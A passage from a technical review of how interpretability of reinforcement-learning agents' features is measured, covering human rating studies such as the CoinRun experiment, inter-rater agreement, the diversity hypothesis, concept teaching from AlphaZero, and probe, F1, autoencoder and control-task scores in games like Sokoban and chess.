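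In free naming, the judge says what the examples have in common. Wittenmayer and colleagues asked other workers for a label of one or two words, or "NA" if they couldn't think of one. They then measured how close in meaning these labels were to their program's names for the same units. The similarity was clearly higher than for names drawn at random, but even a loose match, such as "boat" for a unit that responds to sailing dinghies, would easily beat random names. The comparison also tests the program's names as well as the units. To test only the units, a researcher could compare the workers' labels with one another. The feature is probably coherent if five people independently write "coin", but probably not if they write "coin", "wall", "yellow", "corner" and "NA".

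Ratings also depend on what the judge sees next to the examples. In a separate task, Sun and colleagues showed people three examples of each concept with a short summary written by a language model, and asked them to rate the concept from 1 to 5 for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility. People learn what to look for from the summary, so a good rating may partly reflect how plausible the summary is. The four ratings also aren't independent, because people who find a concept clear will tend to call it comprehensible too.

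The same study suggests that similarly coherent concepts can differ in how useful they are. On beer reviews, two of the older methods had almost the same odd-one-out accuracy, 48% and 50%. But when people used explanations built from these concepts to predict the classifier's output, they were right 83% of the time with the first method and 95% with the second. The samples were small, and the explanations showed how far each concept pushed the classifier towards each answer, so people could have worked out the prediction without understanding the concepts.

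### Control items

Raters who are eager to find patterns can see them in unrelated examples. Researchers can check for this by mixing in fake features, whose examples have nothing to do with each other. Wittenmayer and colleagues mixed 92 random items with 908 real units. Each random item showed five images, with highlighted regions, taken from randomly chosen units. The researchers discarded all answers from any worker who scored a random item above 3, which left 152 workers.

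The rule probably let some careless workers through. Workers answered questions in batches of 20, with fewer than two random items per batch on average. If the order was random, about one batch in seven contained none, and someone who clicked at random through one batch had a nearly even chance of passing. A worker who gave every item a 3 would always have passed, and those answers would have counted towards the 80% that were at least "somewhat consistent", so the share of scores of 4 or 5 is more informative.

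Researchers can also use random items to measure what score a meaningless feature gets, as a baseline for judging the other features. This baseline needs different answers from the ones used to screen raters, because removing everyone who gave a random item a high score guarantees that the remaining scores for random items are low.

This baseline matters even more for agents than for image models. CLIP's training images are so varied that five random regions rarely look alike. CoinRun has only a handful of objects, so five random patches might all contain a bit of wall, and a judge could reasonably give them a 4. Without random items for comparison, an average of 4 could reflect either a coherent feature or the similarity of CoinRun's images. The 2020 study included no random items.

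### The CoinRun ratings

The CoinRun researchers had noticed that they could find interpretable features only in networks trained on many levels. To measure this, they trained agents on fixed sets of levels in seven sizes, from 100 to 100,000, with two agents for each size. They extracted eight features from each agent, 112 in total, and displayed them in an interface that also showed how each feature affected the value function during play. Two of the researchers then scored every feature independently, without seeing the number of training levels, which gave 224 judgements.

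They scored each feature on how consistently it focused on the same objects and on whether its effect on the value function made sense. A background object, for instance, should not affect the agent's chances of reaching the coin. The researchers also tested each agent on 10,000 levels drawn from its training set and 10,000 from the full range of the game. All 14 agents completed more than 99% of the training levels. The table shows the agents' results on unseen levels and all 28 published ratings, each of which is the percentage of features judged interpretable. The last column is the average of the four ratings.

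| Training levels | Unseen levels completed, agent A | Unseen levels completed, agent B | Agent A, rater 1 | Agent A, rater 2 | Agent B, rater 1 | Agent B, rater 2 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.81 | 64.13 | 52.5 | 8.75 | 15 | 3.75 | 20.0 |
| 300 | 66.95 | 67.64 | 22.5 | 8.75 | 13.75 | 6.25 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 74.93 | 73.46 | 11.25 | 10 | 15 | 21.25 | 14.4 |
| 3,000 | 89.87 | 90.36 | 45 | 26.25 | 23.75 | 45 | 35.0 |
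| 10,000 | 97.53 | 97.44 | 90 | 56.25 | 53.75 | 72.5 | 68.1 |
| 30,000 | 98.66 | 98.89 | 75 | 90 | 90 | 83.75 | 84.7 |
| 100,000 | 99.25 | 99.35 | 91.25 | 70 | 96.25 | 77.5 | 83.8 |

The study calls these scores percentages of features, but the raters can't have answered just yes or no. With eight features, yes/no answers could only give multiples of 12.5%, so a score such as 8.75% would be impossible. Every score is a multiple of 1.25%, or one eightieth, which would fit eight features each rated in steps of a tenth. If so, a score of 50% could mean that four features were clear and four were completely unclear, or that all eight were half clear.

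Average ratings rose steeply with the number of training levels, from 16% for agents trained on 1,000 levels or fewer to 84% for those trained on 30,000 or more. But an agent can apparently generalise fairly well before its features make much sense to a person. Agents trained on 3,000 levels completed 90% of unseen levels, yet their features got an average rating of only 35%. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on unseen levels rose from about 63% to 74% while the average rating fell slightly.

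The raters' scores partly measure whether the agent has learned the game in a sensible way, which is close to what the test on unseen levels measures, and adding more raters can't fix this. Suppose an agent trained on 100 levels has a feature that activates at one particular background tile, which indicates how far the agent is from the end of a level it has memorised. A judge could name this feature within seconds, and it affects the value function, but it gets a low mark under the second criterion because background objects should not matter. Some of the relationship between interpretability and generalisation may therefore come from how the researchers defined interpretability. Separate scores for the two criteria would have shown how much, but the published ratings combine them.

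The researchers acknowledged two other flaws. The interface included a graph of the value function, which rises smoothly in agents that have memorised their levels, so a rater could sometimes guess that an agent had trained on few levels. Rating was also tedious, and the researchers stopped once they thought the trend was clear. Stopping early can exaggerate a trend, but probably not enough to produce a rise from 16% to 84%. The imperfect blinding is more worrying, because both raters knew the hypothesis and saw the same graphs. The researchers called the process "subjective and noisy" and the results mainly illustrative.

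### How well the two raters agreed

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same answer, but that can be high by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share expected if the raters answered independently, each with their usual proportion of yeses. Suppose two people judge 100 features, each says yes to 90, and they agree on 84. By chance they would agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$, so kappa is $0.02/0.18$, or about 0.11. If each had said yes to 50 and they again agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

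Kappa suits yes/no answers and other categorical ratings when the same two people judge every item. On a five-point scale, plain kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5, so researchers use a weighted version that penalises larger disagreements more. Neither version can be calculated for the CoinRun ratings because the study published only each rater's total for each agent. Two raters could each give an agent 50% while approving opposite halves of its features.

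The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores like these totals. It applies the definition of reliability from the first section, the share of variation that is real, and splits the rest into two parts:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance between agents, $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance that arises because one rater is more generous than the other, and $\sigma_E^2$ is everything else. The CoinRun study gave no measure of agreement, so the figures that follow are new calculations from the table. The three variances come to about 906, 21 and 182, which gives

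$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{906}{906 + 21 + 182} \approx 0.82.$$

The ordinary correlation between the two raters is almost the same, 0.83. It ignores whether one rater is more generous than the other. If rater 2 had always scored exactly 20 points lower than rater 1, the correlation would be 1, but the intraclass correlation would be lower. Rater 1 scored only about 8 points higher on average, so this difference has little effect here. When different workers judge different items, as in the study by Wittenmayer and colleagues, researchers can't separate generosity from other errors and need a simpler version of the intraclass correlation that combines them.

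The value of 0.82 is fairly high, and averaging the two raters would raise it to about 0.90, but both figures come almost entirely from the difference between agents trained on few levels and agents trained on many. The correlation between the raters is about −0.1 among the six agents trained on 1,000 levels or fewer, and also about −0.1 among the six trained on 10,000 or more. Six agents are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and values as far apart as −0.8 and 0.7 would be compatible with the data. Still, nothing in the table suggests that the raters could agree on which agents within either group were more interpretable.

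When comparing the two agents trained on the same number of levels, the raters agreed on which had clearer features in four of seven cases, about as often as expected by chance.

The typical error in a single rating, the square root of $\sigma_E^2$, is about 13.5 points over all 14 agents and similar within each group. The real variation between agents is smaller within the groups, so the same error obscures it. With an error of that size, two agents scored by the same rater have to differ by about 37 points before the difference is clearly more than noise. The ratings can distinguish an agent trained on 300 levels from one trained on 30,000, but they can't show whether 100,000 levels are better than 30,000 or whether dropout makes features slightly clearer.

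The raters disagreed most about agent A trained on 100 levels, which rater 1 scored at 52.5% and rater 2 at 8.75%. The study doesn't explain the gap, but the background tile may again be the cause. A rater who cares most about consistency would give a fairly high score to a feature that always picks out the same irrelevant object, while one who cares more about whether the effect makes sense would reject it. If so, adding raters would average out the disagreement without resolving it, because the two raters were scoring different things.

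Agreement between raters also doesn't show that they are right. If both raters took a smooth value graph as a sign of memorisation and gave those features lower ratings, this would strengthen both their agreement and the trend. A third rater who saw the patches but not the value function could have checked for this.

### What the ratings say about the diversity hypothesis

The researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis to explain this pattern: interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level. They argue for the "only if" part on the grounds that a person can make sense of a feature only if it is fairly general, and an agent has no incentive to learn general features when it can memorise its training levels. They don't expect the "if" part to hold strictly, since the agent also has to need the feature for its task,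 but they expect it to hold often in practice because they think a lack of diversity is usually what stops agents from generalising.

The ratings support the "only if" claim for the objects in CoinRun. When agents were trained on 100 levels, their features focused on irrelevant background objects, and the value function rose smoothly, as if the agent had memorised the number of steps to the end of each level. The difference from agents trained on 30,000 levels is far larger than the raters' errors, but it is less clear how much of that difference would remain if the raters had been fully blind and had scored only consistency.

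The experiment doesn't show that diversity itself makes features clearer, because training on more levels also improved generalisation, and anything else that improves generalisation might have the same effect. Dropout also helps agents on new levels, so adding it when training an agent on 1,000 levels could test this. If the features became much clearer, generalisation would be the better explanation, while better generalisation with features that stayed obscure would favour diversity. The rating errors are large enough that such a test would need several agents per condition and more than two raters.

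The ratings don't test the most distinctive part of the hypothesis, the phrase "at that level". All 14 agents saw the same few pictures of objects and the same rules of movement, and only the number of layouts varied. The evidence on this point comes from the fully trained network, where the researchers could interpret features for objects but not for textures or combinations of objects. A direct test would vary textures and layouts separately and check whether more variety in each makes the corresponding features clearer.

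Some of the researchers' other results are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Synthesised images failed even for the object features that are supposed to be interpretable. The researchers concluded that a lack of variety in textures may make features harder to interpret at all levels. Retraining with randomly generated object pictures didn't help either, which led them to suggest that diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task requires. That would make the hypothesis harder to refute, because whenever more variety fails to produce clear features, someone can say the task didn't require the agent to deal with that variety. The researchers still considered the hypothesis "highly unproven".

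Nobody appears to have published a replication of the rating experiment. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is on a similar subject and applies interpretability methods to five CoinRun agents with different learning algorithms. But each agent trained on 10 levels for a million steps, so the study doesn't test the effect of changing the number of levels. Swann and colleagues' study of robot models isn't a replication either, because they counted general features instead of asking people to rate them.

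### Who should do the rating

The CoinRun raters had the advantage of having studied the network closely. An outsider might have called a feature that responds to the velocity square meaningless, or not noticed the square at all. But the raters also had a hypothesis and could sometimes guess which agent they were rating, which could have biased their ratings. There were also only two of them, and researchers are seldom willing to rate thousands of features themselves.

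Crowd workers have no stake in the result, and there are plenty of them. Wittenmayer and colleagues paid 10 cents per answer and estimated that 20 answers would take five minutes. At that price, five ratings for each of the 112 CoinRun features would cost about $56 plus the platform's fees, although clips would take longer to rate than pictures. Crowd workers can rate features that anyone can recognise, such as sailing boats. To rate an agent's features, they would at least need a short lesson on the game and some practice with features whose meaning is known. Otherwise, a feature might score low only because the workers had never played the game.

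Domain experts can recognise concepts that other people can't, but there are few of them and they may have a stake in the results. The raters in the Diplomacy study were three developers with experience building and debugging the training pipeline. They knew the agents well and might have favoured some methods of describing them, so the researchers shuffled the descriptions and hid which method had produced each one. The CoinRun raters could have scored the 14 agents' features in the same way, one at a time and in shuffled order, which would have made it harder to guess how many levels an agent had trained on.

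A useful compromise is to have crowd workers rate all the features and experts rate a random sample. If the two groups agree on the sample, the crowd's ratings are probably good enough for the rest. If experts find many features clear that the crowd finds meaningless, that gap is itself worth reporting, because it shows how much knowledge a person needs to understand the agent's features.

### Teaching an agent's concepts to chess grandmasters

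A rating can't show much about a concept that even experts don't know yet. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach such concepts instead. AlphaZero is a program that learned to play chess far better than people by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers looked for directions in the network's activations that separate the continuation AlphaZero chose from one it rejected. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations $t$ moves into the chosen and rejected lines, they wanted the sparsest direction $v$ that satisfies

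$$v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T,$$

or the reverse if the plan is to avoid something. (A direction of all zeros satisfies this condition as it stands, so in practice the search needs a margin.) Each direction is a candidate concept, and positions in which the same inequalities hold serve as examples of it.

The researchers filtered the candidate concepts before showing any to people. They first tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts could be expressed just as well in terms of positions from human games. Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived, so the results provide little evidence about how teachable AlphaZero's concepts are in general.

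The participants were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last phases and never told the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would play.

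All four improved, three of them from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. (The paper gives the last gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16.) Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and 47% after it. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles, would give a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. If the true standard error is close to 0.32, the gain is probably still statistically significant, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

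There was also no control group, since all four players received the same kind of teaching. They may have learned a general lesson, such as to distrust natural-looking moves and search for strange ones, without learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players of this strength look for unusual ideas anyway. Differences in puzzle difficulty could also have affected the results, since each phase had only four puzzles per concept. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they did include a control, and training on examples of a concept worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Some of the grandmasters could also have studied random positions, though with four participants the comparison would have been very rough.

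Even a real gain wouldn't show that the concepts are coherent in the sense that raters judge. Schut and colleagues describe one concept, on which a grandmaster improved from zero to two out of four, as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but they say it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common. A player might learn a pattern that nobody can name, or learn nothing from a feature that everyone can name. Each grandmaster also studied different concepts, so a score that failed to improve could mean either that the concept was obscure or that the particular player had trouble with it. Estimating how reliable the measurement is would require at least two players to study the same concepts.

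## Automated scores that compare features with the known game state

Human ratings are slow and noisy, but in games researchers can measure one of the four properties, concept match, without them. A game's program stores the position of every object in order to draw each frame, so researchers can read labels from the program instead of asking people to look at frames. This takes almost no effort, even for millions of frames. Researchers can also record the game and label a frame with something that happens later, such as "the agent's next move is left".

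### Probes and single-feature detectors

Researchers use these labels in two ways. One is to train a probe, a simple model that learns to read a concept off the activations of a whole layer. For activations $h$ and a yes/no concept $c$, a linear probe estimates

$$P(c = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The researcher fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on labelled frames, then scores the probe on new ones. For a quantity such as a distance, the probe leaves out $\sigma$, and the usual score is $r^2$, the share of the concept's variation that the probe predicts.

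The other way is to test each feature on its own as a detector, using the rule "the concept is present if $z_j > \theta$". This rule has a threshold $\theta$ to choose but no weights to train. The researcher tries every feature and keeps the best one for each concept.

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it catches. F1 combines them:

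$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts correct alarms, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ missed cases. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

Suppose a recording of CoinRun has 1,000 frames, with a coin on the screen in 200 of them. The coin feature is active in 240 frames. A coin is present in 180 of these, and the other 60 are false alarms in which the character is running right at full speed with no coin on the screen. Precision is $180/240 = 75\%$, recall is $180/200 = 90\%$, and F1 is $360/440$, or about 0.82. If the researcher reads the feature only in the right half of the screen and this removes 50 of the false alarms, precision rises to 95% and F1 to 0.92. Plain accuracy is misleading here because coins are absent from most frames. The feature scores 92% even with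 all 60 false alarms, and a detector that is never active scores 80%.

A high probe score shows that the information is present in the layer. It doesn't show that any single feature is understandable. Imagine three channels, each of which responds to two things:

$$A = \text{coin} + \text{speed}, \qquad B = \text{speed} + \text{wall}, \qquad C = \text{wall} + \text{coin}.$$

A probe can recover "coin" exactly by computing $(A - B + C)/2$ and get a perfect score, even though a person who looks at the channels one by one would find three muddled features.

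A sufficiently flexible probe would also succeed on the image itself, since the image contains all the information the network receives about the current frame. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that no layer can add information the input lacked, but a layer can make that information easier to read, much as decrypting a picture does. They therefore run the same probe on the network's input and count only the improvement over that result as the network's contribution.

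A probe that may use only $k$ features is a compromise between the two procedures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports such scores for an autoencoder trained on a language model, Gemma-2-2b. In one set of tests, the probe was right 72% of the time with one feature and 85% with five. Comparing the one-feature and five-feature scores for an agent would show how far its concepts are spread over several features.

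### Early results from Atari and chess

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) made labels of this kind for 22 Atari games in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They used annotated copies of the games' code to work out which of the console's 128 bytes of working memory held, for example, the height of the ball. This gave them 308 variables in total.

Anand and colleagues mainly wanted to compare ways of learning representations without reward, but they also probed agents that had learned from reward for 50 million frames. For each game state variable, a linear probe had to predict the exact value of a byte out of 256 possibilities. The agents' average F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.11 for always guessing the most common value and 0.38 for an untrained network. Anand and colleagues called these results preliminary.

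Scores for individual games are hard to reconcile with how well the agents played. The Pong agent won 21–0, the best possible result, yet its F1 was only 0.09. The highest F1, 0.66, belonged to a Tennis agent that lost on average. This may be partly because the probe gets no credit for being one pixel off. The labels may also be the wrong ones. Norton estimates that a Pong policy needs about five quantities: the height of the agent's paddle, and the ball's position and velocity in both directions. Anand and colleagues' six labels for Pong cover the paddle height and the ball's position, along with the opponent's paddle and the scores, but not the ball's velocity. An agent could also play well using the height of the ball relative to the paddle, which isn't labelled either. So a low score can mean that the agent lacks the information or that it stores it in another form.

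Chess makes labelling even easier, because a program can compute most concepts from the position on the board. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates a position by adding up scores for factors such as king safety and mobility. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as forks and pins. They labelled positions from 100,000 human games and trained probes on AlphaZero's activations for the same positions. Using human games throughout meant that every version of AlphaZero was tested on the same positions.

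Each layer has 16,384 activations, so McGrath and colleagues penalised large weights to make each probe rely on a small number of them. For yes/no concepts they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and reported

$$s = 2 \cdot \text{accuracy} - 1,$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. They repeated this for each of the 20 layers and at many points in training, to map when and where each concept became readable.

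Many concepts became readable, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. After 64,000 training steps, a probe on the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an $r^2$ above 0.75. Checkmate threats by the opponent became easier to predict from layer to layer, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. Information about threats and the balance of material peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. A researcher who scored only the last layer would have concluded that AlphaZero barely represents these concepts. A second training run gave similar maps.

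Some concepts, many of them about pawns, had low scores in every layer, but this may be partly due to the probe. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that marks the square of any queen that can be captured. The penalty on weights could lead the probe to use only the squares where this happens often and miss captures elsewhere, even though the channel contains all the information. They also note that there is no value of $r^2$ above which the network definitely represents a concept.

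### Channels, units and probes in Sokoban

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) compared probes, single channels and autoencoder units on the same agent. The network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 channels covering the game's 10 by 10 grid. The researchers first trained a probe to predict, for every square, which way a box would next move off that square. Its F1 score was 86.4%, and it predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Editing the activations that this probe uses also changed where the agent pushed the boxes. A probe for the target the agent would fill next had an F1 score of only 54.3%.

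They then trained autoencoders on the 32 channel values at each square, with 16 to 64 times as many units as channels, and looked for the best detector of each of the agent's next moves. The table shows the results for two of the four moves, in percent.

| Next move | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Single channel | 85.5 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Left | Autoencoder unit | 96.1 | 63.2 | 76.2 |
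| Left | Linear probe | 83.5 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Right | Single channel | 97.0 | 86.9 | 91.7 |
| Right | Autoencoder unit | 94.6 | 78.5 | 85.8 |
| Right | Linear probe | 97.6 | 87.4 | 92.2 |

Across all four moves, autoencoder units scored on average 5.9% below single channels on F1, even though the units had many more chances to match a concept. The probes, which could combine all the channels, did about as well as single channels, so the network doesn't seem to spread these concepts over several channels, and an autoencoder had little to separate.

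Most of the gap comes from recall. The unit for "left" was more precise than the channel but missed over a third of the moves. The autoencoder may have split the concept in two, so that the missing moves activated a second unit, or it may have lost them altogether. The F1 of the best unit can't distinguish these cases, although the difference matters a lot for understanding the agent.

Ahmed and colleagues found the opposite in a robot model, where autoencoder units matched about three times as many concepts as the network's own coordinates. The Sokoban network is small, with 1.29 million parameters and few concepts. Taufeeque and colleagues also chose their autoencoders partly by looking at the features, so another choice could have given somewhat different scores. It is safest to score an agent's own channels before assuming that an autoencoder's features will be clearer.

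The best channel for target squares had an F1 of 97.8%, but only after the researchers corrected for a one-square shift in its map. Without that correction, it would have looked useless. Another channel was positive at unsolved boxes and targets and negative at solved ones, with an F1 of about 93% for each. The autoencoder had a separate unit for each concept, and both units scored slightly lower than the channel. However, a judge who saw only the channel's strongest positive activations would miss its response to solved boxes and targets.

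### Scoring a whole set of features

The best detector for each concept says little about the other units that respond to it. For their shape-sorting agent, Tan and colleagues score groups of autoencoder units instead. The group $D_c(\tau)$ contains every unit whose precision for the concept $c$ is at least $\tau$, and the score is the share of real cases in which at least one of them is active:

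$$\text{Recall}(c, \tau) = P\big(z_j > 0 \text{ for some } j \in D_c(\tau) \,\big|\, c = 1\big).$$

As $\tau$ rises from 0.30 to 0.98, fewer units qualify, so recall cannot rise. The average recall over this range measures how much of the concept the precise units cover. On 10,000 held-out decisions, it was 1.00 for the four buckets and 0.82 for the four shapes.

The curve does not account for the false alarms that accumulate across a group. Suppose five units share the same 80 correct alarms, but each also has 20 false alarms that the others don't. Each unit has a precision of 80%, but the group's precision is only 44%, because 80 of its 180 alarms are correct. With $\tau$ at 0.8, the groups for shapes had an average precision of 72%, compared with 51% for buckets. Calculating F1 from these averages and the recall gives about 0.68 for buckets and about 0.75 for shapes, which reverses their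 order.

Units that are rarely active can also end up in a group by chance. If the agent uses the four buckets equally often and a unit is active on two random decisions, there is a one in 16 chance that both involve bucket 1, which would give the unit a precision of 100%. In an autoencoder with thousands of units, many could qualify this way. Researchers can require a minimum number of activations, and can choose the units on one set of games and score them on another.

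Karvonen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, do use separate games. They studied language models that learned to predict the next move in written records of chess and Othello games, so these are not agents trained on reward. But the rules determine the board after every move, so a program can label each square just as it can for an agent. Their first score, coverage, takes the best single unit for each property $g$ in a list $G$, such as "white knight on f3", and averages the results:

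$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{j,\,\theta}\, F_1(z_j > \theta;\; g).$$

The second score, board reconstruction, allows several units to represent a property together. The researchers select every unit whose precision for the property is at least 95% on training games. On new games, they predict that the property is present whenever any selected unit is active, then compute F1 for the whole board. Unlike Tan and colleagues' curve, this score falls if the selected units produce false positives.

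*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of how networks pack many features into few dimensions, reports best chess results of 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction. The gap could arise because autoencoders split concepts. Suppose one unit detects the knight on f3 in openings and another detects it in endgames, each with perfect precision but only half of the cases. Each unit alone has an F1 of 0.67, but together they score 1. Low coverage with high reconstruction therefore suggests that the information is present but split among narrow units, and that a person would have to learn many of them to follow one concept. Even so, the autoencoders recovered less of the board than linear probes did.

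A high reconstruction score can also come from regularities in the game. At layer 1, where probes find little information about the board, the reconstruction score was still 0.52 when the researchers included pieces on their starting squares. Many pieces stay where they started for much of the game, so a unit that only tracks how far the game has progressed could predict them. Leaving out those pieces solves the problem in chess. A Sokoban researcher could likewise leave out the outer walls, which are the same in every level.

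### Disentanglement

Disentanglement scores measure whether different features stand for different concepts. They need a list of the true factors that vary in the data, such as the positions of the coin and the character. One such score is the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each of $K$ factors with its own feature and averages how well the pairs match:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{K} \max_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|\rho(z_{\pi(k)}, g_k)\big|.$$

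Here $g_k$ is the value of factor $k$, $\rho$ is the correlation, and $\pi$ assigns a different feature to each factor. In the example with the three muddled channels, if coin, speed and wall vary independently and by the same amount, each channel correlates at 0.71 with each of its two concepts. The MCC is therefore 0.71, even though a linear probe could recover all three concepts perfectly.

Anand and colleagues deliberately measured only what a linear probe can recover, which they call explicitness, and did not measure disentanglement. Chanin uses a version of MCC for autoencoders trained on artificial activations built from 16,384 directions. Because the experimenter knows these directions, Chanin can compare them directly with the autoencoder's, using the cosine of the angle between them instead of a correlation. In a game, researchers know the coin's position but not which direction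 in the agent's activations represents it, so they would have to use correlations between activity and factors.

Those correlations are hard to interpret when the factors vary together. CoinRun always places the coin at the end of a level, so a feature that responds to the long wall there would also correlate with the coin. The researcher would need levels where walls and coins appear independently. Such levels are easy to generate, but the agent may behave strangely in them because it never trained on anything similar.

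### Probes that learn the task themselves

A powerful probe can learn a concept from examples even if the layer makes it hard to read. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this in language models. Suppose a probe has to label each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. It could do well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without using anything the model has worked out about the sentence. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build the control in two steps: give each word in the vocabulary a random label, then relabel the whole text accordingly. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. Its selectivity is

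$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks at labelling parts of speech, but more selective. This is one reason researchers usually prefer linear probes.

The control works because the same words appear in the training and test data, so labels memorised in training also apply in testing. McGrath and colleagues used a weaker control, which gave every chess position its own random number. Since they had removed duplicate positions, no probe could predict the numbers for new positions. Their control can reveal errors such as test data leaking into training, but it can't measure how much a probe memorises.

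For CoinRun, a closer equivalent would be to give each level a random yes/no label that all its frames share. If a probe can predict this label on new frames from the same levels, it can recognise levels. It might then "detect" a nearby coin by recognising a part of a level that always contains one.

Time can give a probe the same kind of shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this in language models. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising them. One control gives all states at the same position one random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by averages of 0.28 and 0.26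 in the two models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Researchers could similarly shuffle an agent's labels among frames with the same step number.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks as unrealistically simple because each word always gets the same random label, whereas "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points less than on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but another test showed the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption, behind control tasks, that the representation contains no information about the control task. If the model represents which word it is reading, a probe can use the word's identity to look up its random label.

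The same objection is even stronger for agents. An agent that has memorised 100 levels may well have features that identify the level, so a high score on the control task could reflect the agent rather than the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats low selectivity only as a sign that researchers can't tell what the probe relied on. A simple extra check is to test the probe on levels left out of its training data. Another option is to measure how complicated the probe has to be. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) does this by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, which is a small number when the concept is easy to read from them.

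None of these checks rules out a stand-in, meaning another concept that varies with the labelled one. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict the output of their agent's own value function and got an $r^2$ between 97.7% and 99.7%, depending on the layer. They think the probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on. Each step carries a small penalty, so that count almost determines the value. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can't distinguish a concept from a stand-in that works equally well on new positions. Changing one while holding the other fixed would help, but that may be impossible in chess. For instance, a queen that shields its king from attack can't move out of danger without exposing the king to check.

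### Rare concepts

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, apparently to gain time to plan. They trained a probe to detect this "pacing" to find out whether the network represents it. The probe's F1 was 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a detector that always predicts pacing.

The second figure reveals how rare pacing is. If a concept is present in a share $q$ of frames, always saying yes has a precision of $q$ and a recall of 1, so

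$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1 + q}.$$

An F1 of 12.8% means $q$ is about 6.8%. Always predicting no would be right 93% of the time, so accuracy would be useless here.

Taufeeque and colleagues consider 31.0% not much better than 12.8% and take it as a sign that the network doesn't represent whether it is pacing. That may be too strong. If the probe's precision and recall were both 31%, its positive predictions would be right about 4.5 times as often as random ones, so the activations must contain information related to pacing. That information could be a proxy for pacing, such as an unfinished plan. The result suggests that the network contains weak evidence of pacing, but that a linear probe can't use it to detect pacing reliably.

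The usual remedy is to balance the data, as McGrath and colleagues did, but that can make a detector look much better than it is in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. On balanced data its precision is 90%. If the concept is present in only 6.8% of frames, its precision falls to about 40%, because far more frames can produce false alarms. Balanced data are fine for comparing layers, but monitoring an agent requires knowing the precision at the concept's natural rate.

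Anand and colleagues dropped variables that hardly changed so that constant guesses wouldn't get misleadingly good scores. But this can also remove the rare events that an auditor would most want to detect. It would be more informative to keep these variables and report precision and recall separately, along with the concept's frequency and the score for always saying yes.

### Concepts that nobody listed

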